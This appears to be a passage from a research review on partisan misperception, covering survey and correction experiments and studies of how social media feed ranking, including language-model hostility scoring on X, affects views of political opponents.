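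Americans overestimate the size of many kinds of small groups, including ones with no link to a party. In two YouGov polls covering 43 groups, people estimated on average that 30% of American adults were gay or lesbian, when about 3% are. Ahler and Sood's respondents gave a similar estimate, 32%, for the share of Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual, so much of their error may have little to do with Democrats.

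A simplified version of the hedging account is:

Answer = w × hunch + (1 − w) × expected size

Here w is the weight people put on their own hunch. The last column of the table shows what this formula predicts for Ahler and Sood's survey, assuming that every hunch is exactly right, that people expect any group to make up half of a party, and that w is 0.4.

| Group | True share | Average guess | Guess predicted from hedging alone |
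|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 41.9% | 39.6% |
| Democrats in a union | 10.5% | 39.3% | 34.2% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Republicans from the South | 35.7% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
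| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The predictions assume that nobody has a false belief about either party, yet they miss the real averages by only about three points. So the inflated guesses aren't enough to prove that people hold stereotyped beliefs. The close fit doesn't prove that people were hedging either, because eight averages are easy to fit with a well-chosen weight.

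Hedging does not easily explain two other results from Ahler and Sood. They asked some participants to divide a party among several categories so that the answers added up to 100. These participants estimated that 19% of Republicans earned less than $50,000, when the true figure was 41%. Hedging among, say, four income brackets would have moved their guesses toward 25%, but not below it. Other participants answered with a slider that started at each group's true share of the whole adult population. They moved it up to an average of 39% for Republicans earning over $250,000. People seem to overestimate how many opponents fit the stereotype, though the size of the error is uncertain.

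Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people also miscount what they have just seen. Participants in their experiments saw sets of Black and White faces and then estimated how common each was. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. Hedging toward their expectations can't explain that result if people expect a minority to be less than half. When a group made up a quarter of the faces, participants overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was White. Kardosh and Sklar attribute the overestimation to people noticing and remembering members of minorities more, though they accept that hedging plays a part too. If they are right, a user could overestimate the size of a conspicuous group even if the feed showed it in exact proportion.

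Hedging also accounts for much of the error in *The Perception Gap*. On average, 66% of Republicans took what Yudkin and colleagues classed as the mainstream side of a statement, so a Democrat who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have been off by an average of 16 points. Democrats were actually off by 19. A Republican who guessed the same way about Democrats would have been off by 21 points, while Republicans were actually off by 27.

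Yudkin and colleagues found that the less partisan Americans, who made up 60% of the sample, had an average error of only 16 points, and that the most politically disengaged were the most accurate of all. They take this as a sign that the errors reflect more than trouble with numbers. But a person who answered 50% to every question would also be off by about 16 points, so the disengaged may just have been giving noncommittal answers.

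Strong partisans' guesses were much less accurate than answering 50% would have been. The most committed conservatives guessed that 29% of Democrats opposed completely open borders, when 71% did. The most committed progressives guessed that 26% of Republicans thought many Muslims were good Americans, when 70% did. Someone who knew the true figure and hedged toward 50% would still have guessed above 50%, so these partisans must have either believed something false or been willing to say something false.

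On scales of political position, hedging has the opposite effect. Unsure people answer closer to the midpoint, which makes the parties look closer together, so hedging can't explain why Levendusky and Malhotra's respondents thought the parties were twice as far apart as they were. The more likely cause is that respondents had to give a single number. Dias and colleagues found that people placing 20 tokens to represent a party tended to place the extreme ones first, which suggests that extreme members come to mind most easily. Someone who gives only one answer may never think of the less extreme members.

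Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people to estimate each party's position by giving a single number or by placing tokens. People who gave single numbers put the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart on an 11-point scale, depending on the issue. Those who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart, and the real distance was 3.0 to 3.7. The question format therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the exaggeration. The rest is hard to reconcile with their finding, from a representative sample, that people don't exaggerate the average opponent's position. The experiment used an online convenience sample, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

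Dias and colleagues point out that a stereotype that comes to mind first can still influence what people do, because much political judgement is quick. Such stereotypes also seem to affect how people say they feel. According to *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020), people asked about "Democrats" or "Republicans" in general think of politically engaged ideologues, but many people are indifferent to the typical member of the other party.

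More in Common accepts that different statements would probably have produced different gaps. It says it called a view extreme if the opposing party would call it extreme. A critic in The Week's *Is America's political divide just one big misunderstanding?* suggested that the study might be "flat-out wrong" and that Americans understand each other perfectly well.

The immigration statement gives some support to this suspicion. Someone who wants to admit almost nobody could still agree that "properly controlled" immigration can be good for the country. A Democrat who guesses 52% may be thinking of the immigration policies Republicans vote for, and may be right about those. Similarly, More in Common's later *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* found that 93% of Republicans believe Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past, while Democrats guessed 35%. That guess shows a low opinion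 of Republicans, but not whether Democrats know what Republicans want schools to teach.

The exaggeration is therefore real but probably smaller than the headline figures, and it is clearest among strong partisans. The finding that people underestimate how much views vary within the other side seems more robust, since neither payment nor skill with numbers made their estimates of this variation more accurate in Dias and colleagues' studies.

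### What corrections change

Ahler and Sood tested the effect of correcting people in two online experiments with 1,036 and 821 participants. Some people guessed the make-up of the other party and then learned the true figures. Others only guessed, and a control group answered the main questions before doing either.

The corrections made people's beliefs about the other side more accurate. In the second experiment, people's average error fell from 27.7 points to 6.1 by the end of the survey. In the first, partisans who had learned the truth were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to place the typical opponent at an extreme position, such as taxing all income above a certain amount at 100%. They also rated the other party 6.4 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer. In the second experiment, people's ratings of how they would feel about things like an opponent marrying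 into the family improved by only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Learning the facts may not be the main reason people's feelings warmed. People who guessed but never learned the answers felt nearly as warm as those who learned them, and the 1.5-degree difference was not statistically significant. Ahler and Sood suspect that having to write down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is. If so, some of the apparent effect of information comes from stopping to think, which would be hard to reproduce in a feed.

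Other researchers have tried to change what people would condone, based on the idea that people support violence or rule-breaking partly because they expect it from the other side. Braley and colleagues (2023) used this idea to explain why voters who value democracy take part in undermining it. Mernyk and colleagues (2022) reduced partisans' support for violence by giving them accurate data on their opponents' support for it. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports that Jewish and Arab citizens in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

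The largest test of such corrections is Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues' *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). A megastudy is a single experiment that compares many treatments using the same measures and control group. Voelkel and colleagues invited ideas from academics and campaigners, received 252, and chose 25. They randomly assigned 32,059 American partisans to a treatment or a control condition, and measured several attitudes on scales from 0 to 100.

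Corrections did best at reducing support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. In the most effective treatment, participants estimated how much most opponents supported such actions, then saw survey data showing that this support was quite low. Participants' own support averaged 5.8 points lower than the control group's 26.5, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for this field.

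A different correction reduced support for partisan violence the most. A short video showed Democrats and Republicans discovering that the other side was less extreme on immigration, and dehumanized them less, than they had expected. Viewers' support for violence fell by 2.8 points, about a quarter of the control group's average of 10.8.

Other approaches worked better for reducing animosity, which was measured by combining the feeling thermometer with how much money people would share with an opponent. A video of British people with opposing views getting along reduced it by 10.5 points, while a chatbot that corrected people's beliefs about the parties' policy positions reduced it by 3.3. A designer who only wanted users to feel warmer toward opponents would therefore do better to show them likeable opponents, whether typical or not, than to teach them what opponents believe.

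Reducing animosity toward political opponents does not, in general, make people less willing to excuse violence, and it is less closely tied to lower support for undemocratic practices than many in the field had assumed. Voelkel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between a treatment's effect on animosity and its effect on support for undemocratic practices, while academics they surveyed had predicted 0.46. For support for violence, the correlation was −0.02.

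One accurate correction reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. It told participants that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as a large number of COVID-19 deaths, in return for a better chance of winning the next election. Three other treatments had the same unwanted effect, but Voelkel and colleagues doubt that there is a single cause, because the effect came from different political groups in each case. They also advise expecting a correction to change only attitudes related to its content. For example, learning that Republicans are younger than you thought probably won't change your views on election rules.

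These results come from paid volunteers who had to go through the material. Someone scrolling through a feed can skip it, and will also see plenty of posts that contradict it. Because the control group was untreated, the comparison also can't show how much of the effect came from being told the truth and how much came from having to guess first. Ahler and Sood had the same problem.

### How long the effects last

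About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again, from the control groups and ten of the more successful treatments. Among treatments that had worked at first, the effect on animosity had shrunk to 32% of its original size, the effect on support for violence to 53%, and the effect on support for undemocratic practices to 7%. If that last figure applied to the best correction, its effect would have fallen from 5.8 points to 0.4.

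Only one of the ten retested effects on undemocratic practices and violence was still statistically significant. This is limited evidence that the effects faded, because the retest averaged fewer than 800 people per condition. If a two-point effect on violence shrank by half, it would be about 0.05 SD, and detecting it would take about 6,300 people per group by the formula in the previous section. The drop in the estimated effects is better evidence of fading, though the estimates are imprecise.

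In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) found the same pattern across the wider literature. They pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and estimated that they reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, an effect that decayed within two weeks. That average isn't specific to corrections, because the treatments "included everything from correcting misperceptions about the rival party" to quite different approaches, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*.

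The problem seems to be more that the effects fade than that the findings are unreliable. Voelkel and colleagues retested some treatments from earlier published papers on animosity, and these worked again.

The effects of conversation also fade. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, people who talked with a supporter of the other party about their idea of a perfect day felt 9 degrees warmer toward that party's voters afterwards and were much more likely to think that opponents respected their side. Both effects had disappeared three months later. Beliefs about what opponents think can therefore revert along with feelings toward them, although these conversations weren't designed to correct misperceptions.

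A feed might do better because it can repeat a message every day for months. Voelkel and colleagues mention feed algorithms as one way to deliver stronger or more frequent doses. However, Holliday and colleagues ran two large experiments that gave people several treatments at once or repeated them, and concluded that such interventions "are not, on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, 2025, *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*). The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, covered in a later section, delivered its content through real feeds and found no effect on how much violence people thought the other side would support.

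The effects may fade because people forget the figures, and if so, a reminder should restore the effect. But people may also remember the figures and still drift back to their old attitudes, in which case better information won't help much. Ahler and Sood checked what people had learned, but only at the end of the same survey. A study that measured both beliefs and attitudes weeks later could distinguish between these explanations, and it would be the most useful study to run before building a ranker.

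### Accuracy as an end and as a means

People who value accuracy for its own sake can argue that misperceptions affect how people vote. If a Republican votes for a candidate mainly to stop the open borders she thinks most Democrats want, she is acting on a mistake, whatever she feels about Democrats. Democrats could also reasonably complain that she is holding them responsible for a view most of them reject.

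No experiment can establish that accuracy is valuable in this way. Surveys can only show how inaccurate people's beliefs are, and corrections can show whether people learn. By that standard, Ahler and Sood's corrections succeeded. They would count as a failure if people forgot the truth within a fortnight, but these studies didn't measure that. Anyone who takes this view also has to decide which beliefs are worth correcting, since a voter who misjudges the share of Republicans over 65 wrongs hardly anyone.

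Yudkin and colleagues found that people with larger perception gaps are more likely to call their opponents hateful or brainwashed. In Dias and colleagues' data, people who saw more diversity in the other party liked it somewhat more (by about 0.14 SD for each SD of perceived diversity) and worried less that it would break democratic rules. But these are correlations, and dislike may make people imagine their opponents as extreme and all alike. Experiments avoid this problem, and they suggest that correcting beliefs reduces hostility only weakly. Correction works better at reducing support for breaking democratic rules, at least for a short time.

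Those encouraging results also depend on which facts the researchers chose to present. They mostly corrected beliefs that were too pessimistic, but an accurate feed would also show bad news about the other side. In the megastudy's control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 out of 100, but willingness to vote for candidates of one's own party who had violated democratic principles averaged 52.5. Participants who learned how few of their opponents support undemocratic practices became less supportive themselves. None of the 25 treatments told participants how willing their opponents were to vote for candidates who had violated democratic principles, and doing so might have had the opposite effect.

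## Whether ranking by engagement distorts the picture

Many people blame social media feeds for partisans' mistaken beliefs about each other. In the usual account, a few people write most of the political posts, and they are more extreme than their group as a whole. Their hostile posts draw more clicks and replies than calm ones, so the ranker shows hostile posts to more people. Readers then assume these posts are typical of the whole group.

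All of this could be true even if the ranker caused little of the distortion. In a made-up example, a party has 100 members on a platform. Ten are hardliners who each post ten times a day, and the other 90 each post once a day.

| | Hardliners' share |
|---|---|
| Party members | 10% |
| Posts in a chronological feed | 53% |
| Posts in a feed whose ranker favours hardline posts two to one | 69% |

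A reader who took the posts in the ranked feed as a fair sample of members would overestimate the share of hardliners by 59 percentage points. Turning off the ranker would remove only 16 points of that error, because the other 43 come from how much the hardliners post.

### Who posts and what spreads

Robertson and colleagues (2024), in a review article excerpted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, report that 3% of accounts are toxic but produce 33% of the content. If so, the average toxic account posts about 16 times as much as the average non-toxic one. They compare social media to a funhouse mirror, arguing that the norms people see online are more extreme than those offline, which leaves users with false ideas of what most people find acceptable.

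Toxic accounts aren't necessarily politically extreme, and extremists can be polite. But *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies as evidence that a politically extreme minority writes most of the political content people see.

Posts about the other side also spread further. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's political opponents, such as "leftist" or the name of a senator. Each additional such word was associated with about 67% more shares, after they controlled for factors such as follower count. The increase was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the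 author's own side made no significant difference, and each negative emotional word was associated with only about 14% more shares.

Many of the posts that named opponents were probably hostile, or at least made readers angry, since each word about opponents was associated with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. But some weren't hostile. One of the most widely shared posts from liberal outlets just announced that Trump had been impeached.

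The kind of post that draws engagement can change in a crisis. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and Biden's withdrawal from the election eight days later. Hostility toward opponents was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more predictive right after each event.

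These studies can't separate users' preferences from the effects of ranking. A post may collect shares because people enjoy attacking their opponents, or because the platform showed it to more people. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

Their data also show that a user can learn about the out-group in two ways. A Democrat who reads Democratic politicians sees Republicans as their opponents describe them. If she sees popular Republican posts instead, many will be attacks on Democrats, and she may conclude that Republicans hate her more than they do. Showing her more posts by Republicans would not correct that impression.

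### What the ranker adds

To isolate the ranker's effect, researchers need to compare the posts it selects with those the same user would have seen without it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, the ones a chronological feed would have shown.

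Users then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and said how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was and said whether it expressed hostility toward the author's opponents and whether they felt better or worse about each side after reading it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

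| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

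Both left-leaning and right-leaning users felt worse about the out-group after reading tweets from the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers had misjudged the tone of some, and got similar results. Users wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer.

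This is good evidence that Twitter's ranker made feeds angrier and more partisan, but only indirect evidence about accuracy, because a tweet can make a reader think less of Republicans by truthfully reporting what they believe. Still, if the people who post most are already more extreme than their party, a ranker that ranks partisan tweets higher probably makes readers' picture of that party less accurate.

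The audit may understate the ranker's influence. People find some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, so the ranker also partly shapes the chronological feed. On the other hand, participants rated each tweet on the spot, and the effect on their feelings may not have lasted. They were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey).

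Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that user had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and the two feeds' effects on users' feelings about the out-group did not differ significantly.

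A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore leave them with a worse picture of their opponents, because they would hear less from the out-group and just as much from its critics. But the test used a very small pool of tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed posts from the other side that were more civil, if there had been any. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

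X's ranker also changed whose posts users saw. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in each of several hundred users' chronological and ranked feeds. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% of those in the ranked feed, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%.

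Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds. This is a large relative increase in exposure to the out-group, but the activists whom the ranker promoted most were on the user's own side.

In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that switching Facebook users to a chronological feed cut their exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Facebook did not rank by engagement alone, and other parts of its system may have been limiting content from unreliable sources.

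Simulations can change only how much a ranking counts engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization (2025)* simulated a ranking system and checked it against experiments with human participants. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalization, the content that users with extreme views consumed became more popular.

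### From posts to beliefs about a group

A distorted feed does not harm readers' perception if they know it is distorted and correct for it. The least tested part of the argument is whether readers do this.

In three studies, Brady and colleagues messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a tweet about a heated political topic, such as a Supreme Court confirmation hearing, and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In all three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale, while guesses about happiness were roughly right. People who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate outrage more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

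Readers may overestimate how angry people are partly because some people exaggerate their anger in posts to impress their own side, and readers take those posts at face value.

In the next experiment, 600 people each saw one of two simulated feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported the same level of outrage, but earlier readers had greatly overestimated the outrage in one feed's tweets. Participants who saw that feed rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. Earlier readers, who rated the same tweets one at a time, gave them an average of 5.3. This suggests that people give extra weight to the angriest posts when they judge a group, so a feed could leave an exaggerated impression even if angry posts were no more common in it than in reality.

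In a further experiment, 1,200 people guessed how members of the network felt about their political opponents on the feeling thermometer. The average guess was 16 degrees after the angrier-looking feed and 48 after the other. After the angrier-looking feed, people also judged the network to be more ideologically extreme and outrage to be more acceptable there. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that an error had duplicated some observations from the first three studies. After correcting it, Carriere reproduced all the reported effects.

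These experiments show that people judge a group of strangers by the posts they see, as would be expected when they have no other information. They don't show that people would change their minds about Republicans in general. A woman who has worked with Republicans for twenty years has other evidence, and might dismiss the people in the feed as cranks. Brady and colleagues also didn't know how outraged the network as a whole really was, so they could compare the two groups' guesses with each other but couldn't check their accuracy.

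Overgaard (2024) proposes in *Perceiving Affective Polarization in the United States* that social media content shapes people's beliefs about what others think and feel, particularly how much partisans dislike each other, and that these beliefs then affect how people feel about the other side. If so, an angry feed could make people hostile by convincing them that the other side hates them. But the 2020 survey by Lees and colleagues suggests this effect has limits. Ranked feeds had been in wide use for years, yet before the election people's guesses about how much the other party disliked them were about right on average.

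### What happened when people switched feeds

The largest experiments on ranking took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

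The switch led people to spend much less time on the platforms and raised the political share of what they saw. Facebook users also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But affective polarization, polarization over issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 SD, so any average effect over that period was probably very small.

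Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning a ranking algorithm off is a poor test of what happens when people start using it. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, so they could compare people who switched in either direction with people who kept the same feed.

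Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way had no such effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

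The difference seems to come from the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the ranker off doesn't undo this, because people keep following the accounts they found through it. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

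Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021, made a similar criticism of the 2020 experiment. She told the Washington Post, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), that by then thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed.

If follow lists matter this much, changing them should do more than changing the order of posts. Van Bavel's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* describes experiments that paid X users a small amount to unfollow the most divisive political accounts. A month later, they reported 23% less animosity toward other political groups. Nearly half chose not to refollow the accounts, and those who kept their new feeds still reported less animosity 11 months later. The effect lasted much longer than those of one-off corrections,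 though people who were happier without the accounts were presumably the most likely to stay away from them.

### Why unchanged attitudes leave perception open

None of these results shows whether ranking makes people's beliefs about the out-group less accurate. Measures of affective polarization track feelings, and beliefs can change a lot while feelings barely change. In one of Ahler and Sood's experiments, corrections removed most of people's error about the other party but improved their feelings only slightly. Similarly, X's ranker changed what people thought about Trump and Ukraine without changing how warmly they felt toward either party. If ranking made beliefs about the out-group less accurate, a survey of feelings could easily miss it.

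A chronological feed is also inaccurate. In the example of the 100 party members, it still shows hardliners at five times their real share. When two feeds are both misleading, an experiment that compares them measures only the difference between them, which may be small even if both do considerable harm. A later section covers a comparison of engagement-ranked and chronological feeds on Bluesky that examines this more directly.

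Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. The participants' friends still saw feeds ranked by engagement and passed on what they found there. Politicians and activists kept writing the kind of posts that rank well in those feeds. If ranking distorts perception mainly by changing what people post, an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds will detect little of this effect.

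These reasons justify more research but don't show that the effect exists. Studies that measured people's perceptions have found no effect so far. In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, which left less political news and more ideologically moderate content. According to Iyer, this had no detectable effect on how polarized people thought politics was. Actual polarization was the same for users with and without reshared posts, so if the two groups' average beliefs didn't differ, neither did their average error. The trial by Stray and colleagues found no change in how much support for violence people attributed to the other side. Neither experiment compared an engagement ranker with a chronological feed, and each covered only one kind of belief, but both results count against a large effect.

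### Other sources of the same mistakes

The surveys in *Perceived Political Polarization* show that Americans exaggerated the distance between the parties long before ranked feeds existed. Ranked feeds therefore can't have started the error, though they may have made it worse.

Partisan news, rather than engagement ranking, could be what distorts people's view of the other party. Gauthier and colleagues note that only a quarter of US adults call social media their main source of news. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that cable channels could explain an increase in political polarization about as large as the one between 2000 and 2008. They measured how far apart voters were, not how accurately voters saw each other, but a channel that can change its viewers' politics can presumably also change how they see the other party.

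Politicians may matter even more, because voters see far more of a party's leaders than of its ordinary supporters and may reasonably assume that the supporters agree with the people they elect. In the data collected by Rathje and colleagues, members of Congress also got the largest increase in shares from naming their opponents. If a Democrat judges Republicans by the president they voted for, no selection of posts by ordinary Republicans will fully correct her beliefs.

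Comparing frequent and infrequent users of social media helps to check its effects. Rathje and colleagues cite research showing that polarization grew most among older Americans, who use social media least. In the survey by Lees and colleagues, people who often posted about politics were no worse at judging the other side's dislike than people who seldom did. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) draw on such research to reject the view that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. They also dispute that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to false and inflammatory content.

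These explanations overlap with the case against rankers, because cable clips and politicians' speeches also circulate in feeds, where the angriest excerpts do best. A television producer looking for a story may also start with whatever is popular on X. A ranker can therefore influence how someone who has never opened the app sees the other party. Comparing users with non-users would miss this influence because it reaches both groups.

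On current evidence, engagement ranking probably contributes modestly to misperception, less than either unequal posting or politics outside the feed. This estimate is uncertain because none of these studies randomly varied an engagement ranker and then compared users' beliefs about the out-group with the out-group's actual answers. Such an experiment would need to include people who are new to a platform, since the ranker has already helped long-time users choose whom to follow.

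## Ranking for less hostility or for approval from both sides

Two alternatives to engagement ranking are often proposed to correct misperception. One moves hostile posts down the feed. The other, bridging-based ranking, moves posts up when people who usually disagree both approve of them. Both could make users' beliefs about the other side more accurate as a side effect, but neither maximizes accuracy.

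### How a language model scores hostility

A ranker has to recognise hostile posts before it can move them. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took eight attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues had measured in people and wrote instructions for rating how strongly a post promotes each one:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
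- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of political facts

A post gets 1 to 3 points for each of eight attitudes, so its total lies between 8 and 24. To rate dislike of the other party, for example, the rater looks for partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post with neither gets 1 point, a post with one gets 2, and a post with both gets 3. The rules for the other seven attitudes also include emotion or exaggeration.

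Two of the researchers scored 405 political Facebook posts by hand and agreed closely. GPT-4, given the same instructions, ranked the posts in a similar order (its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores). The older GPT-3.5 matched the human total scores about as well, but its ratings for undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates agreed with the researchers' ratings no more than chance. A total can apparently be accurate even when some of the ratings in it are wrong, probably because name-calling and emotion raise most of the eight ratings together.

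The instructions don't require raters to check whether a post is true or whether its author is typical of a party. Suppose a Republican writes, truthfully, that she is heartbroken and furious about the closure of her son's school. Emotion alone is enough for 2 points on six of the eight attitudes, so her post scores at least 14. Someone else calmly writes that 70% of Republicans want to close their local public schools, a figure he made up. A rater who doesn't know the real figure might give that post 2 points for a one-sided use of facts and 1 for everything else, a total of 9. A ranker that puts low scores first would place his made-up claim above her true account.

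To test the scores, Jia and colleagues built a mock feed of 60 posts and randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions or to no feed. People read for about seven minutes, then rated the other party. The table gives their average animosity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feed | Animosity toward the other party |
|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 78.7 |
| Balanced between left and right | 77.5 |
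| Ranked by engagement, with warnings over hostile posts | 75.0 |
| Ranked by engagement, with hostile posts replaced | 74.4 |
| Chronological | 73.6 |
| Hostile posts at the bottom | 73.3 |
| No feed | 70.1 |

Putting hostile posts at the bottom reduced animosity by 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with engagement ranking. A second experiment with 558 people, using GPT-4's scores, found an effect of the same size. But the chronological feed reduced animosity almost as much without scoring any posts, and people who saw no feed were the least hostile. Most of the benefit in this experiment may have come from dropping engagement ranking rather than from scoring posts on the eight attitudes.

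### The experiment on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, applied the method to real feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The journal Science published the study in 2025. The 1,256 people who completed it were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

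Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it reached the screen. One program picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then checked each one for the eight attitudes, and the system flagged every post that expressed at least four. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that participants saw, and a tenth of all posts, were flagged. A post could be flagged without supporting violence or rule-breaking, because dislike of opponents, reluctance to mix with them, general distrust and biased use of facts tended to occur together.

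The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of them near the top. Both began with three days of unchanged feeds, followed by seven days of treatment.

A flagged post moved down by its position times the number of attitudes it expressed times ten. A post in third place with four attitudes therefore fell 120 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant viewed in a day. The researchers didn't remove any posts, as Jia told Northeastern University's news site, but participants whose feeds demoted flagged posts saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.

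| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, survey after the experiment | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 degrees (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
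| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Those for the final survey come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small or nearly twice the estimates. But the results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the two experiments tested opposite changes and feelings moved in the expected direction in both. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth to about three years' growth in American affective polarization. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

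The researchers surveyed participants the day after the treatment ended and not again, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted. The effects on anger and sadness didn't appear in that final survey. Support for violence, support for undemocratic practices and the other attitudes on the list didn't change significantly either, once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. This fits the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, in which treatments that reduced animosity often didn't change those attitudes.

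Piccardi and colleagues did not report what participants believed about the other side, such as how many of its supporters condone violence. Someone might feel 2 degrees warmer toward Republicans because her picture of them became more accurate, because it became less accurate, or because she spent a week feeling less angry.

### Whether hiding hostility misleads users

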